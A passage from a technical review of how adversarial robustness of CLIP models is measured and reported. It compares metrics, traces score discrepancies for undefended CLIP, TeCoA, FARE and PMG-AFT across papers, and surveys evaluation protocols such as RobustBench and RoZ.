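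*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed reporting a whole curve across radii instead of accuracy at one radius. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that the choice of radius can heavily bias a ranking of classifiers, and recommends curves as the standard tool. It also finds that a suitable radius depends on the data, which is a problem for CLIP tests because they use one radius for a whole suite of datasets.

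A tester can compute the whole curve without running a separate attack for each point. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image. Suppose a model already misclassifies one of five images, and the smallest successful changes to the others are 0.6/255, 1.4/255, 2.5/255 and 5/255. Its accuracy is 80% on clean images, 60% at 1/255, 40% at 2/255 and 20% at 4/255. The curve is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attacks may miss smaller changes that would work.

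Approximating robustness curves for large datasets and state-of-the-art classifiers is computationally very intensive because it requires strong attacks, according to *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers*. Testing at three or four radii, as Schlarmann and colleagues did for ViT-B/32, takes less computation and is enough to reveal that two curves cross.

Condensing the curve into one number brings back the original problem, because which model scores higher depends on the upper end of the range. With straight lines between the points, the ViT-B/32 version of FARE averages 39.2% accuracy between zero and 2/255, and TeCoA averages 39.0%. Between zero and 4/255, FARE averages 25.3% and TeCoA 28.6%.

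### What a mean loss leaves out

An average loss may not describe any of the datasets well. The table shows how much clean accuracy TeCoA2 and FARE2 lost on some of the 13 zero-shot datasets, calculated from the scores in *Robust CLIP*.

| Dataset | Undefended CLIP | Loss with TeCoA2 (points) | Loss with FARE2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 62.6% | 36.5 | 37.2 |
| StanfordCars | 77.9% | 27.8 | 7.4 |
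| Flowers102 | 79.2% | 27.4 | 8.6 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 31.8% | 17.8 | 5.1 |
| OxfordPets | 93.2% | 13.2 | 2.1 |
| Caltech101 | 83.3% | 2.6 | −1.5 (a gain) |
| Mean of all 13 | 72.9% | 13.0 | 5.9 |
| Median of all 13 | 77.9% | 10.4 | 2.4 |

EuroSAT alone accounts for almost half of FARE2's total loss. Without it, FARE2 loses 3.3 points on average, and less than that on most datasets. FARE2 therefore loses little on photographs of pets or everyday objects but a lot on satellite images, where it does slightly worse than TeCoA2. The mean loss of 5.9 points is a poor estimate for either kind of image. TeCoA2's losses are spread more widely, but EuroSAT, StanfordCars and Flowers102 still make up more than half of the total.

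Measuring losses in percentage points also understates the damage on hard datasets. TeCoA2 loses 17.8 points on FGVC Aircraft and 27.8 on StanfordCars. But CLIP's accuracy is much lower on FGVC Aircraft, so the loss is 56% of CLIP's accuracy there and 36% on StanfordCars.

In an average, gains on some datasets can offset losses on others. TRAG loses 6.0 points on average, but it gains 9.3 on ImageNet and loses 20.9 on EuroSAT and 20.7 on Food101. Test-time defences instead gain accuracy on EuroSAT. Jiang and colleagues found that random noise alone raised clean accuracy on EuroSAT from 42.55% to 53.24% and their own defence raised it to 53.51%, while TeCoA lowered it to 16.36%. Their defence lost an average of 1.9 points of clean accuracy over all 16 datasets, but 2.8 points without EuroSAT.

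Some papers also average over attacks, which is harder to justify because a model's lowest score is the tightest upper bound on its robust accuracy. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* reports the mean of each model's scores under PGD-10, CW and AutoAttack. TGA-ZSR scored 37.93%, 38.24% and 0.07%, and its mean of 25.41% ranks it above FARE, whose mean is 22.08%. But FARE's lowest score is 20.97%, far above TGA-ZSR's 0.07%. Other papers measured about 30% for TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack, so the 0.07% may come from a fault in this test or in this copy of the model. Either way, the mean hides a score that needs an explanation.

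### One number for clean and robust accuracy

Readers often want a single score for the clean-robust tradeoff. The simplest is the sum of clean and robust accuracy, or half of it, the arithmetic mean. Lu and colleagues report the harmonic mean, which for clean accuracy c and robust accuracy r is

H = 2cr / (c + r).

FARE2 and TeCoA2 at a test radius of 4/255 show how much the choice matters.

| Model | Clean | Robust at 4/255 | Sum | Harmonic mean |
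|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE2 | 67.0% | 20.5% | 87.5 | 31.4 |
| TeCoA2 | 60.0% | 27.0% | 87.0 | 37.2 |

FARE2 scores slightly higher than TeCoA2 on the sum of clean and robust accuracy, but TeCoA2 scores clearly higher on their harmonic mean. FARE2's clean accuracy is 7.0 points higher than TeCoA2's, and its robust accuracy is 6.5 points lower. The sum weights both equally. In the harmonic mean, a small change in robust accuracy r counts (c/r)² times as much as an equal change in clean accuracy c. Halfway between the two models, c is 63.5 and r is about 23.8, so a point of robust accuracy counts about seven times as much as a point of clean accuracy.

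The choice between arithmetic and harmonic means can also change which design of a defence scores better. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* tested two extra terms in AdvFLYP's loss, one that preserves predictions and one that preserves image embeddings, and averaged clean accuracy with accuracy under AutoAttack. The embedding term had the higher average, at 46.26 against 45.63. With harmonic means calculated from the same scores, the prediction term is ahead, at 44.15 against 43.52.

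The sum of clean and robust accuracy can be high even for a model with no robustness. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* gives undefended CLIP a mean score of 31.04, although its accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.05%. In the results of Cui and colleagues at 4/255, undefended CLIP has a clean accuracy of 65.60% and almost no robust accuracy, so its sum is about 65.6. Three of the seven defences have lower sums, at 62.6 for TGA-ZSR, 59.6 for PMG-AFT and 51.4 for TeCoA, and FARE's is the same as CLIP's. The harmonic mean, by contrast, is close to zero for undefended CLIP and 20.3 for TeCoA.

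Neither weighting is correct for every user, but a weight can have a practical meaning. If attackers alter a share q of the images that a system receives, its expected accuracy is

(1 − q) · c + q · r.

The arithmetic mean of clean and robust accuracy is the expected accuracy when q, the share of images that attackers alter, is 50%. At 4/255, FARE2 has a higher expected accuracy than TeCoA2 when q is below about 52%, and undefended CLIP has a higher expected accuracy than FARE2 when q is below about 22%. If attackers alter 1% of images, the expected accuracies are 72.2% for undefended CLIP, 66.6% for FARE2 and 59.7% for TeCoA2. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but attackers often aim for the serious ones, so a low q alone does not make an undefended model the better choice.

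The order of the calculation also matters. A tester can take the harmonic mean of the two averages, as in the table above, or take it for each dataset and then average the results. The second method gives 29.4 for FARE2 and 35.6 for TeCoA2, about two points lower than the first, because a dataset with robust accuracy near zero also gets a harmonic mean near zero. The ranking stays the same here, but scores from papers that use different methods aren't comparable.

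Gains in robustness are similarly ambiguous, because a paper can state them in percentage points or as a ratio. In Wang and colleagues' tests, PMG-AFT beats TeCoA by 4.99 points under PGD-10 and 7.58 under AutoAttack. Relative to TeCoA's score, those leads are 19% and 73%, and the second is larger mostly because TeCoA scores much lower under AutoAttack. Ratios become useless when the baseline is undefended CLIP. AdvFLYP with both extra terms keeps 37.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 750 times CLIP's 0.05%, and the ratio would be undefined if CLIP had scored 0.0%.

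Papers often write a gain in points with a percent sign, so readers can mistake it for a relative gain. Cui and colleagues give TRAG's gains as 2.5% and 1.5%, meaning points of clean and robust accuracy. In relative terms, both gains are 4.4%. Papers also need to name the baseline for a gain. Jiang and colleagues report an average gain of 43.31 points over undefended CLIP, but the measure of progress is the gain over the best earlier test-time defence, which is 5.96 points.

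*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) uses two further measures. Relative robustness is the gain in accuracy points on a robustness test set after a change to the model, and it does not count any loss on clean images. Effective robustness is the model's accuracy on the robustness test set minus the accuracy expected there from ordinary models with the same clean accuracy. Subtracting the expected accuracy is useful for sketches or unusual photographs, because models with higher clean accuracy tend to do better on them anyway. It would change little for adversarial attacks, because undefended models score close to zero whatever their clean accuracy.

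### Models that no other model beats on both measures

A comparison can also avoid weights. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and robust accuracy and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier, which contains the best choice for any sensible weighting.

On the 13 zero-shot datasets, FARE4 has higher clean accuracy than TeCoA2 (61.1% compared with 60.0%) and higher robust accuracy at 4/255 (32.4% compared with 27.0%). FARE4 is therefore a better choice for a user who cares enough about robustness to prefer TeCoA2 to FARE2. FARE4 also dominates TeCoA4, so the frontier consists of undefended CLIP, FARE2 and FARE4. The frontier at 2/255 consists of the same three models.

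A frontier built from averages has the same weaknesses as those averages. If the average includes ImageNet, TeCoA4's robust accuracy at 4/255 rises to 32.8%, ahead of FARE4's 32.5%, and TeCoA4 joins the frontier despite having six points less clean accuracy. The 0.3-point lead is within the sampling error, so a tester should count one model as better only if the difference exceeds that error.

Many training methods have a setting that trades clean accuracy against robustness, so reporting one result per method can mislead. *LORE* (2025) examined a simple way to protect clean accuracy, which is to add to FARE's loss a penalty on the distance between the new and original embeddings of each clean image. The paper varied the strength of the penalty, plotted the resulting frontier, and described the tradeoff as poor. A test at a single strength could not have shown whether the problem was the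 penalty itself or the strength chosen.

Cui and colleagues varied the weight of TRAG's guidance term in the same way. A larger weight raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, and across the tested range both stayed above the scores of all the baselines at 2/255. Results over a range of weights are stronger evidence than a single point, but each baseline appears with only one setting. They also plot the tradeoff on the 16 test datasets, so choosing the weight from that plot fits it to the test data. A fair comparison would vary each method's main setting, plot a curve for each, and choose the final settings on separate datasets.

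## The same model in different papers

OpenAI released one set of weights for the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, so every paper that tests undefended CLIP ViT-B/32 should be testing the same network. When two papers report different scores for it, the difference must come from the attack, the images, the wording of the classes or a mistake, not from training.

### Robust accuracy between 17% and 0.1%

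Published averages for this network at 1/255 differ by a factor of almost 200.

| Average | Attack | Tested by | Datasets | Class sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.38% | PGD-10 | Wang and colleagues | 16, including ImageNet and TinyImageNet | "This is a photo of a" |
| 5.14% | PGD-100 | Yu, Zhang and Xu | 15, the same without ImageNet | "This is a photo of a" |
| 2.70% | PGD-10 | Xing and colleagues | 16, with Country211 instead of TinyImageNet | "a photo of" |
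| 1.74% | AutoAttack, standard version | Wang and colleagues | the same 16 as in the first row | "This is a photo of a" |
| 0.3% | APGD with cross-entropy and with targeted DLR | *Robust CLIP* | 13, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S | several templates, averaged |
| 0.09% | AutoAttack, standard version | Yu, Zhang and Xu | 15, without ImageNet | "This is a photo of a" |

The 5.14% and 0.09% are averages of the scores that Naghavian and Tavassolipour copied from Yu, Zhang and Xu. In a later table, Naghavian and Tavassolipour report 4.90% for undefended CLIP under the same attack. The 4.90% fits an average that still includes ImageNet, with a score of about 1.2% on that dataset.

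The number of attack steps does not explain the 17.38%, because Xing and colleagues also used ten steps and measured 2.70%. The one dataset missing from their suite, TinyImageNet, adds only 0.02 points to the higher average. Ten steps can therefore be enough to make CLIP misclassify nearly all images. The remaining possible causes of the high score are the step size, a rounding fault or some other error in the attack code.

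PCAM, STL-10, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contribute 11.2 of the 17.38 points of excess. In the PGD-100 test by Yu, Zhang and Xu, these datasets contribute 1.9 of the 5.14 points.

The disagreement between the two standard AutoAttack runs also comes from three of these datasets. In the test by Wang and colleagues, undefended CLIP kept 13.47% accuracy on STL-10, 8.98% on CIFAR-10 and 3.90% on CIFAR-100, and an average of 0.13% on the other 13 datasets. Yu, Zhang and Xu measured less than 0.1% on each of the three. The 13-point gap on STL-10 is too large to be chance in a sample of 512 images.

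Attacking these small images at their original size would have limited the attacker, but Schlarmann and colleagues did that too, and their average over the whole suite was still only 0.3%. Their scores on all datasets add up to less than five points, compared with 26 points for the three datasets in the other test, so image size cannot by itself explain the difference. The three datasets had unusually high scores under both PGD-10 and AutoAttack, so the fault may lie in how the code prepared the images.

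The gap between 0.3% and 0.09% is less important. An average of 0.3% is about 39 of 13,000 images still classified correctly under attack, and all of them could have come from PCAM, where Schlarmann and colleagues ran only one attack. Yu, Zhang and Xu evidently tested more images, at least on CIFAR-10, where their score of 0.01% equals one image in the full test set of 10,000.

The choice of datasets explains almost none of the spread. The test suites of Wang and colleagues, of Yu, Zhang and Xu, and of *Robust CLIP* share eleven datasets. The following averages are calculated from the individual scores on those eleven.

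| Attack and tester | Published average | Average on the 11 shared datasets |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10, Wang and colleagues | 17.38% | 21.28% |
| PGD-100, Yu, Zhang and Xu | 5.14% | 5.10% |
| AutoAttack, Wang and colleagues | 1.74% | 2.49% |
| Two APGD attacks, *Robust CLIP* | 0.3% | below 0.5% |
| AutoAttack, Yu, Zhang and Xu | 0.09% | 0.11% |

Comparing scores on the same datasets widens the gap between the highest and lowest, so the choice of datasets doesn't explain it. The wording of the classes doesn't explain it either, because Wang and colleagues used one template for both of their scores, which differ by more than 15 points. That leaves the attack, including how well it ran on each dataset.

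### Clean accuracy, where no attack is involved

Reported clean accuracy also differs between papers, though it should be easier to reproduce because the tester only runs unaltered images through the network. Wang and colleagues report an average of 59.98% for undefended CLIP on their 16 datasets, while Lu and colleagues report 64.45%. Naghavian and Tavassolipour give 64.42% in the table that seems to include ImageNet.

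Xing and colleagues report an average of 61.51%, but it would be about 64.2% with TinyImageNet in place of Country211. Once the datasets match, three of the four averages are within 0.3 points of each other, and only the one from Wang and colleagues differs by more.

The individual scores show where the difference comes from. Naghavian and Tavassolipour copied the second column of scores from Yu, Zhang and Xu.

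| Dataset | Wang and colleagues | Yu, Zhang and Xu | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 32.42% | 85.34% | +52.92 |
| Flowers102 | 48.82% | 65.47% | +16.65 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 8.70% | 20.25% | +11.55 |
| Food101 | 75.00% | 83.89% | +8.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.52% | 88.06% | −1.46 |
| Caltech256 | 84.76% | 81.73% | −3.03 |
| StanfordCars | 55.27% | 52.02% | −3.25 |
| EuroSAT | 50.84% | 42.59% | −8.25 |
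| Average of the 15 shared datasets | 59.85% | 64.77% | +4.92 |

Caltech101, Flowers102 and FGVC Aircraft account for the whole gap in the average. On the other 12 datasets, Wang and colleagues' average is 0.6 points higher.

The Caltech101 score is almost certainly not a fair measure of CLIP. In the same paper, CLIP scored 84.76% on Caltech256, a later collection of the same kind of photograph with more than twice as many categories. Possible causes are the prompt template, the preprocessing, the test split and the subset of images.

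Wang and colleagues report using the template "This is a photo of a", as do Naghavian and Tavassolipour for their own tests, which follow the setup of Yu, Zhang and Xu. If the copied scores also used it, the template can't explain the gap. The lists of class names could still differ. One list might have "737-800" where another has "Boeing 737-800", and EuroSAT's categories are often run-together labels such as "AnnualCrop", which some testers rewrite as ordinary words. Neither paper prints its lists. Different names could plausibly move the EuroSAT score by eight points, but a 53-point drop on everyday objects would need badly wrong names.

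**Preprocessing.** Wang and colleagues converted every image to 224 × 224 pixels. This can be done by squashing the picture or by cropping its edges, which may remove the nose and tail of an aircraft. But a fault in this step should lower scores on most datasets with large photographs, whereas the scores on StanfordCars and Caltech256 are slightly higher in their test.

Caltech101 has no official test set, so each tester chooses one. Flowers102 has an official validation set with ten pictures of each flower and a larger test set in which some flowers are much more common than others. CLIP did not train on labelled images from either set, so both are legitimate choices, but they weight the categories differently, which could move a score by several points.

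**Subsets.** The Caltech101 and Flowers102 results also fit the pattern of 512-image samples seen elsewhere in Wang and colleagues' tables. On both datasets, the clean scores of undefended CLIP, TeCoA, PMG-AFT and the model they fine-tuned on clean images all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 512. For undefended CLIP, these would be 166 on Caltech101 and 250 on Flowers102.

Testing on the first 512 images without shuffling could explain the gap between 85% and 32%, but testing on a random 512 could not. In alphabetical order, with capitals first and the background folder left out, Caltech101 begins with "Faces" and "Faces_easy". These two categories contain 435 pictures each and show the same people, so the first 512 images would all be faces, and the test would mostly measure whether CLIP can tell two nearly identical labels apart.

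This explanation fits both the low score and the small differences between models. All four clean scores on Caltech101 lie between 28% and 33%, although the same models range from 73% to 85% on Caltech256. It is still a hypothesis, which could be tested by running the released code with shuffled images. The case is weaker for FGVC Aircraft, because CLIP's 8.70% isn't a multiple of 1/512.

Smaller differences of two or three points in clean accuracy seem normal between papers, even for an identical network. On ImageNet, Schlarmann and colleagues measured 62.2% with averaged templates, while Wang and colleagues measured 61.99% and Xing and colleagues 59.69%, both with one template.

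### How a low starting point hides a loss

The unusual clean scores affect how much clean accuracy PMG-AFT appears to lose in the same paper. Wang and colleagues call its clean accuracy comparable to CLIP's because the average falls only 4.27 points, from 59.98% to 55.71%. The average falls 17.49 points, from 64.77% to 47.28%, in the scores that Naghavian and Tavassolipour copied, and 10.73 points in the test by Lu and colleagues.

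Part of the difference is a floor effect. A model that starts at 8.70% on FGVC Aircraft can lose at most 8.70 points there.

| Dataset | PMG-AFT's clean loss, Wang and colleagues | PMG-AFT's clean loss, Yu, Zhang and Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 1.96 points | 8.64 points |
| Flowers102 | 5.86 points | 29.81 points |
| FGVC Aircraft | 2.45 points | 15.54 points |

These three datasets contribute 0.6 points to the average loss in the first test and 3.6 in the second, which explains about three of the 13 points between the two estimates. The remaining ten points come from datasets where the two papers report mostly similar results for undefended CLIP, so they probably tested different copies of PMG-AFT.

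### The original TeCoA, tested again

A defence is harder to compare across papers than undefended CLIP, because researchers often retrain it. Schlarmann and colleagues separated the effect of retraining from the effect of the test. They trained a TeCoA model with their own settings, then ran both it and the ViT-B/32 TeCoA checkpoint (the saved weights) released by Mao and colleagues through the same attacks on the same datasets.

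Both models were trained on ImageNet at 1/255. Mao and colleagues trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) with a two-step attack. Schlarmann and colleagues trained for two epochs with a ten-step attack, so both recipes used 20 attack steps per training image. They also trained a FARE model in the same way.

| Measurement | Undefended CLIP | TeCoA, original | TeCoA, retrained | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
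| ImageNet, clean | 62.2% | 54.6% | 70.3% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.0% | 35.8% | 53.2% | 32.9% |
| Zero-shot average, clean | 64.1% | 50.3% | 53.1% | 60.5% |
| Zero-shot average, 1/255 | 0.3% | 38.2% | 38.2% | 38.0% |

On ImageNet, the retrained model is 15.7 points better than the original on clean images and 17.4 points better under attack. On the zero-shot datasets, it is 2.8 points better on clean images but no better under attack, where the original leads by 0.5 points at 2/255 and 0.2 points at 4/255, both within sampling error. The new training recipe made TeCoA much better at the task it was trained on but did not improve its robustness on other datasets. The recipes differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

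The choice of TeCoA copy can reverse its comparison with FARE. On ImageNet, FARE's clean accuracy is 7.5 points higher than the original TeCoA's but 8.2 points lower than the retrained copy's. On the zero-shot datasets, FARE leads in clean accuracy by 10.2 points over the original and 7.4 over the retrained copy. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA themselves, which made their own method's main advantage look smaller and is a good reason to trust that advantage.

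Schlarmann and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay by training FARE models, then used the same values for TeCoA. They conclude that these settings don't put TeCoA at a disadvantage. The evidence supports this in comparison with the original recipe, but it doesn't show that the settings are the best ones for TeCoA.

For a FARE model trained at 4/255, raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001 increased robust accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255 from 29.6% to 34.2% but lowered average zero-shot clean accuracy from 48.6% to 44.4%. Schlarmann and colleagues preferred the lower rate for its zero-shot accuracy, which they measured on the same datasets they used for the final comparison. These differences are as large as many of the gains claimed for new losses.

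### What a weak baseline does to a claimed gain

"Weak baseline" can mean two things, and they distort a gain in opposite directions. The older method may be badly trained, which makes the new method's lead too large. Or the attack may be too weak against the baseline, which makes the baseline look too robust and the lead too small. If an attack overstates the robust accuracy of the new model by e_new and that of the baseline by e_base, then

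claimed gain = true gain + e_new − e_base.

The errors cancel only if the attack is equally weak against both models. That isn't safe to assume, since PMG-AFT's accuracy was lower under CW than under PGD-100 in tests by Lu and colleagues.

The results for CAW, a confidence-aware method, show how a baseline trained elsewhere can affect a reported gain. Naghavian and Tavassolipour copied TeCoA's PGD-100 average of 28.87% from Yu, Zhang and Xu, which puts CAW 6.0 points ahead at 34.91%. They also trained a model with only the first term of CAW's loss, a cross-entropy loss on attacked images that is essentially TeCoA's loss. That model scored 30.39%, which reduces CAW's lead to 4.5 points. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 45.58% compared with 44.15% for the copied TeCoA.

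CAW leads this in-house version of TeCoA by 4.5 points. About a quarter of its lead over the copied baseline therefore seems to come from training or testing differences unrelated to the new loss terms. The comparison is approximate because the table containing the 30.39% figure apparently mixes averages over 15 and 16 datasets.

### TeCoA's gain of 31 points

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* reports a gain of more than 31 points for TeCoA, averaged over ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets. Later papers report gains from 4 to 38 points for models they also call TeCoA. All the figures below are for ViT-B/32 at 1/255.

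| TeCoA trained on | Tested by | Attack | Undefended CLIP | TeCoA | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (original checkpoint) | *Robust CLIP* | Two APGD attacks | 0.3% | 38.2% | 37.9 |
| TinyImageNet | Lu and colleagues | AutoAttack, "rand" version | 0.51% | 28.74% | 28.2 |
| TinyImageNet | Yu, Zhang and Xu | AutoAttack, standard version | 0.09% | 27.23% | 27.1 |
| TinyImageNet | Lu and colleagues | PGD-100 | 3.46% | 29.86% | 26.4 |
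| TinyImageNet | Xing and colleagues | PGD-10 | 2.70% | 26.54% | 23.8 |
| TinyImageNet | Yu, Zhang and Xu | PGD-100 | 5.14% | 28.87% | 23.7 |
| TinyImageNet | Wang and colleagues | PGD-10 | 17.38% | 26.96% | 9.6 |
| TinyImageNet | Wang and colleagues | AutoAttack, standard version | 1.74% | 10.33% | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wang and colleagues | PGD-10 | 17.38% | 21.35% | 4.0 |

The re-test by Schlarmann and colleagues supports the original claim and shows a larger gain, probably because undefended CLIP scored lower than in the original test. If TeCoA also reached about 38% in the original test, a gain of 31 points would put undefended CLIP at about 7%, which is within the range other papers report for it under PGD attacks. This is a guess, because the original paper's abstract gives only the difference between the two accuracies.

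The choice of attack changes TeCoA's gain over undefended CLIP mainly by changing undefended CLIP's score. In the four PGD tests of models trained on TinyImageNet, TeCoA's score ranges from 26.5% to 29.9%, while undefended CLIP's ranges from 2.7% to 17.4%. If Wang and colleagues had measured 2.7% for undefended CLIP, as Xing and colleagues did, their gain for TeCoA would have been 24.3 points instead of 9.6.

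Their AutoAttack result needs a different explanation, since undefended CLIP scores near zero under that attack and TeCoA scores 17 to 18 points lower than in the other two papers. On SUN397, a set of photographs of places, their TeCoA fell from 19.21% under PGD-10 to 0.21% under AutoAttack. The TeCoA that Yu, Zhang and Xu tested fell only from 19.70% under PGD-100 to 17.41% under AutoAttack. The two networks scored about the same under PGD, so the one that fell to 0.21% may have had masked gradients, although an error in the AutoAttack run could also explain the result.

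The choice of datasets has a small effect on TeCoA's average gain over undefended CLIP. In the AutoAttack scores from Yu, Zhang and Xu, the gain is 27.4 points on the 11 datasets that also appear in *Robust CLIP* and 27.1 on all 15. PCAM affects the average more than the other datasets do. TeCoA scores 47.12% on it, slightly below chance, and undefended CLIP scores 0.22%, so a model that ignored the images would show nearly the same gain. Without PCAM, the average gain on the remaining 14 datasets is 25.7 points.

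Training data has a larger effect. When Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 instead of TinyImageNet, TeCoA lost 5.6 points, about as much as PMG-AFT did. This cut TeCoA's gain over undefended CLIP by more than half because undefended CLIP's score was so high.

No paper compares ImageNet and TinyImageNet as cleanly, but the published scores allow a rough estimate. The original checkpoint averages 38.2% over 13 datasets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, which share their categories with its training data. Even if it scored 60% on both, which is generous for a model of this size, it would average about 34% on the other 11. The TinyImageNet model that Yu, Zhang and Xu tested averages 27.5% on those 11 under AutoAttack.

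That leaves a gap of at least six or seven points. Some of it probably comes from the test, because Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 images at their original size, which limits the attacker. If this raised the score on each of those datasets by ten points, it would account for 2.7 points of the gap. The other four or so would come from training on ImageNet, differences in the training recipe and the averaged templates. We can't tell from the published scores how much each of these three contributed.

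## Protocols that let others check a claim

Many conflicts between papers remain unexplained because the papers leave out the step size, the list of test images or the trained weights. Common rules for testing defences predate CLIP, and researchers have since built benchmarks for CLIP. None of these covers everything that a claim about a robust CLIP model depends on.

### The 2019 checklist

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sorts common mistakes in testing defences into three groups. The first group contains severe mistakes that can invalidate a claim, such as not stating a threat model, not trying an adaptive attack, not reporting clean accuracy, or not releasing code and weights. The second group contains pitfalls such as relying on one kind of attack or stopping an attack too early. The third group applies to fewer defences.

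Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They let a defender keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. TTC, a test-time defence for CLIP, can keep its random noise secret because it draws new noise for each image, but it can't keep its algorithm, threshold or number of steps secret.

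Carlini and colleagues also see no justification for assuming that the attacker is unaware of the defence. Most papers on test-time defences for CLIP make this assumption. Carlini and Wagner tested an unaware attacker in 2017, but only to show that some defences failed even against that attacker. They regret not making this explicit and ask others not to cite that work in support of the assumption.

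The checklist also covers how to combine attacks. If one attack breaks images 1 to 3 out of ten and another breaks images 3 to 5, each attack alone leaves 70% accuracy, but only 50% of the images survive both. Papers that print separate columns for PGD-100, CW and AutoAttack don't report this combined accuracy.

Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences don't satisfy them all. The list also doesn't cover how the classes are worded, the logit scale or which datasets go into an average.

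### RobustBench and the defences it excludes

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, ran the tests themselves. Their leaderboard ranks image classifiers by accuracy under standard AutoAttack, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 4/255 on ImageNet. For ImageNet they drew a random 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images and published the list of those images. To enter a model, a developer must provide a public paper and the weights. An entry without weights can appear temporarily, marked as unverified, if the developer has run AutoAttack. A separate column gives the lowest accuracy any attack has reached, so outsiders can correct a score.

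AutoAttack's results vary little between runs. When Croce and colleagues repeated it with four random seeds on each of four models, the standard deviation was below 0.02 points for every model.

They exclude three kinds of classifier:

- Models whose gradients are generally zero, because gradient attacks can't work on them and gradient-free attacks are weaker.
- Models that behave randomly, because the same image can get different answers and noisy gradients weaken standard attacks.
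- Models that run an optimisation loop for each image, because calculating gradients through the loop is very difficult or expensive.

Croce and colleagues excluded some defences from their leaderboard because they knew of no standard attack that works reliably across them, and they preferred a narrower leaderboard to inflated scores. They said they would lift the restrictions if a reliable test became available, and named test-time defences as a possible extension.

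Under these rules, fine-tuned CLIP models such as TeCoA, FARE and PMG-AFT would qualify. TTC breaks two rules because it adds random noise and searches for a counterattack. CLBP breaks one because it uses random copies of the image. ATAC seems to satisfy all three because its flips and rotations are fixed and it runs no search. AutoAttack would then run on the complete system rather than on plain CLIP.

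Croce and colleagues also added a warning to the AutoAttack software that appears when the gradient-free Square attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached. When they published their description, only the network by Xiao and colleagues had triggered it. CLIP evaluations that use the "rand" version of AutoAttack or only its APGD attacks can't trigger this warning because they don't run Square.

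Researchers can still test a defence properly when it falls outside the rules. Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, run an ordinary classifier twice and, in the second pass, switch off the neurons that matter least for the class predicted in the first. On RobustBench's standard test, this raised robust accuracy by an average of 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, 4.9 on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 on ImageNet. They reported a gain of about 1.5 points under adaptive attacks they built against their own method. This gain is much smaller than those claimed for test-time defences on CLIP, but the test was much harder.

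RobustBench's published description covers no zero-shot datasets, and all the models it covers are ResNets or wider variants of them. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) adds colour changes and small spatial distortions but has the same restrictions. Developers could submit a CLIP model as an ordinary ImageNet classifier by fixing the sentence for each of the 1,000 categories. But TeCoA4 would then rank well above FARE4, although the two are practically tied on the zero-shot datasets.

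### Benchmarks that include CLIP

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* introduced a benchmark called RoZ (Robustness on Zero-shot) for undefended CLIP. It contains seven sets of naturally different images, three sets of artificially altered ones and 11 attacks. Ten of the attacks change pixels slightly, and the eleventh writes a wrong category name on the image.

The pixel attacks ran at 8/255, and the strongest left every CLIP model with 0% accuracy, so accuracy couldn't be used to compare them. RoZ therefore also includes the median size of the smallest successful change, which under the DeepFool attack was about 0.2/255 for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 1.25/255 for a ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet labels. Writing a wrong category name at eight places on each ImageNet picture cut CLIP's accuracy from 63.40% to 45.06%, and that of the model trained on labels from 78.73%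 to 75.03%.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adversarial fine-tuning helps with such pictures. Its 22 models include four versions of FARE and two of TeCoA. One test set, RTA-100, has 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words physically attached, and another is ImageNet-A. For a third, the researchers evolved text prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day" until an image generator produced animal pictures that a classifier got wrong.

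Robust CLIP scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, lower than standard CLIP on both. The ImageNet-A result agrees with *Double Visual Defense*. The RTA-100 result, which concerns misleading words, has less support. Jia and colleagues compare families of models, so differences between the networks in each family may contribute to their results. They also publish most scores only as charts, which makes the comparison hard to check.

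A table in Fu's 2026 survey comes closest to ranking CLIP defences on a zero-shot suite. It compares six defences on nine datasets under PGD-10 at 1/255. Fu concludes that defences that need no training are more robust than fine-tuned models, but doesn't say whether the attacker knew about the defence. The scores for undefended CLIP, FARE, PMG-AFT and a defence called COLA all have a zero in the second decimal place, but most of TTC's scores don't. The table therefore probably combines results from several papers, although Fu describes the settings as the same.

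| Protocol | Pixel attack | CLIP defences tested | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 checklist | Advice, no fixed test | None | None |
| RobustBench | Standard AutoAttack | None | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet |
| RoZ | Ten attacks, without AutoAttack | None | CIFAR-10, ImageNet and variants of both |
| Jia and colleagues | None | Six fine-tuned models | ImageNet and hard or misleading images |
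| Fu | PGD-10 | Three fine-tuned, three that need no training | Nine zero-shot datasets |

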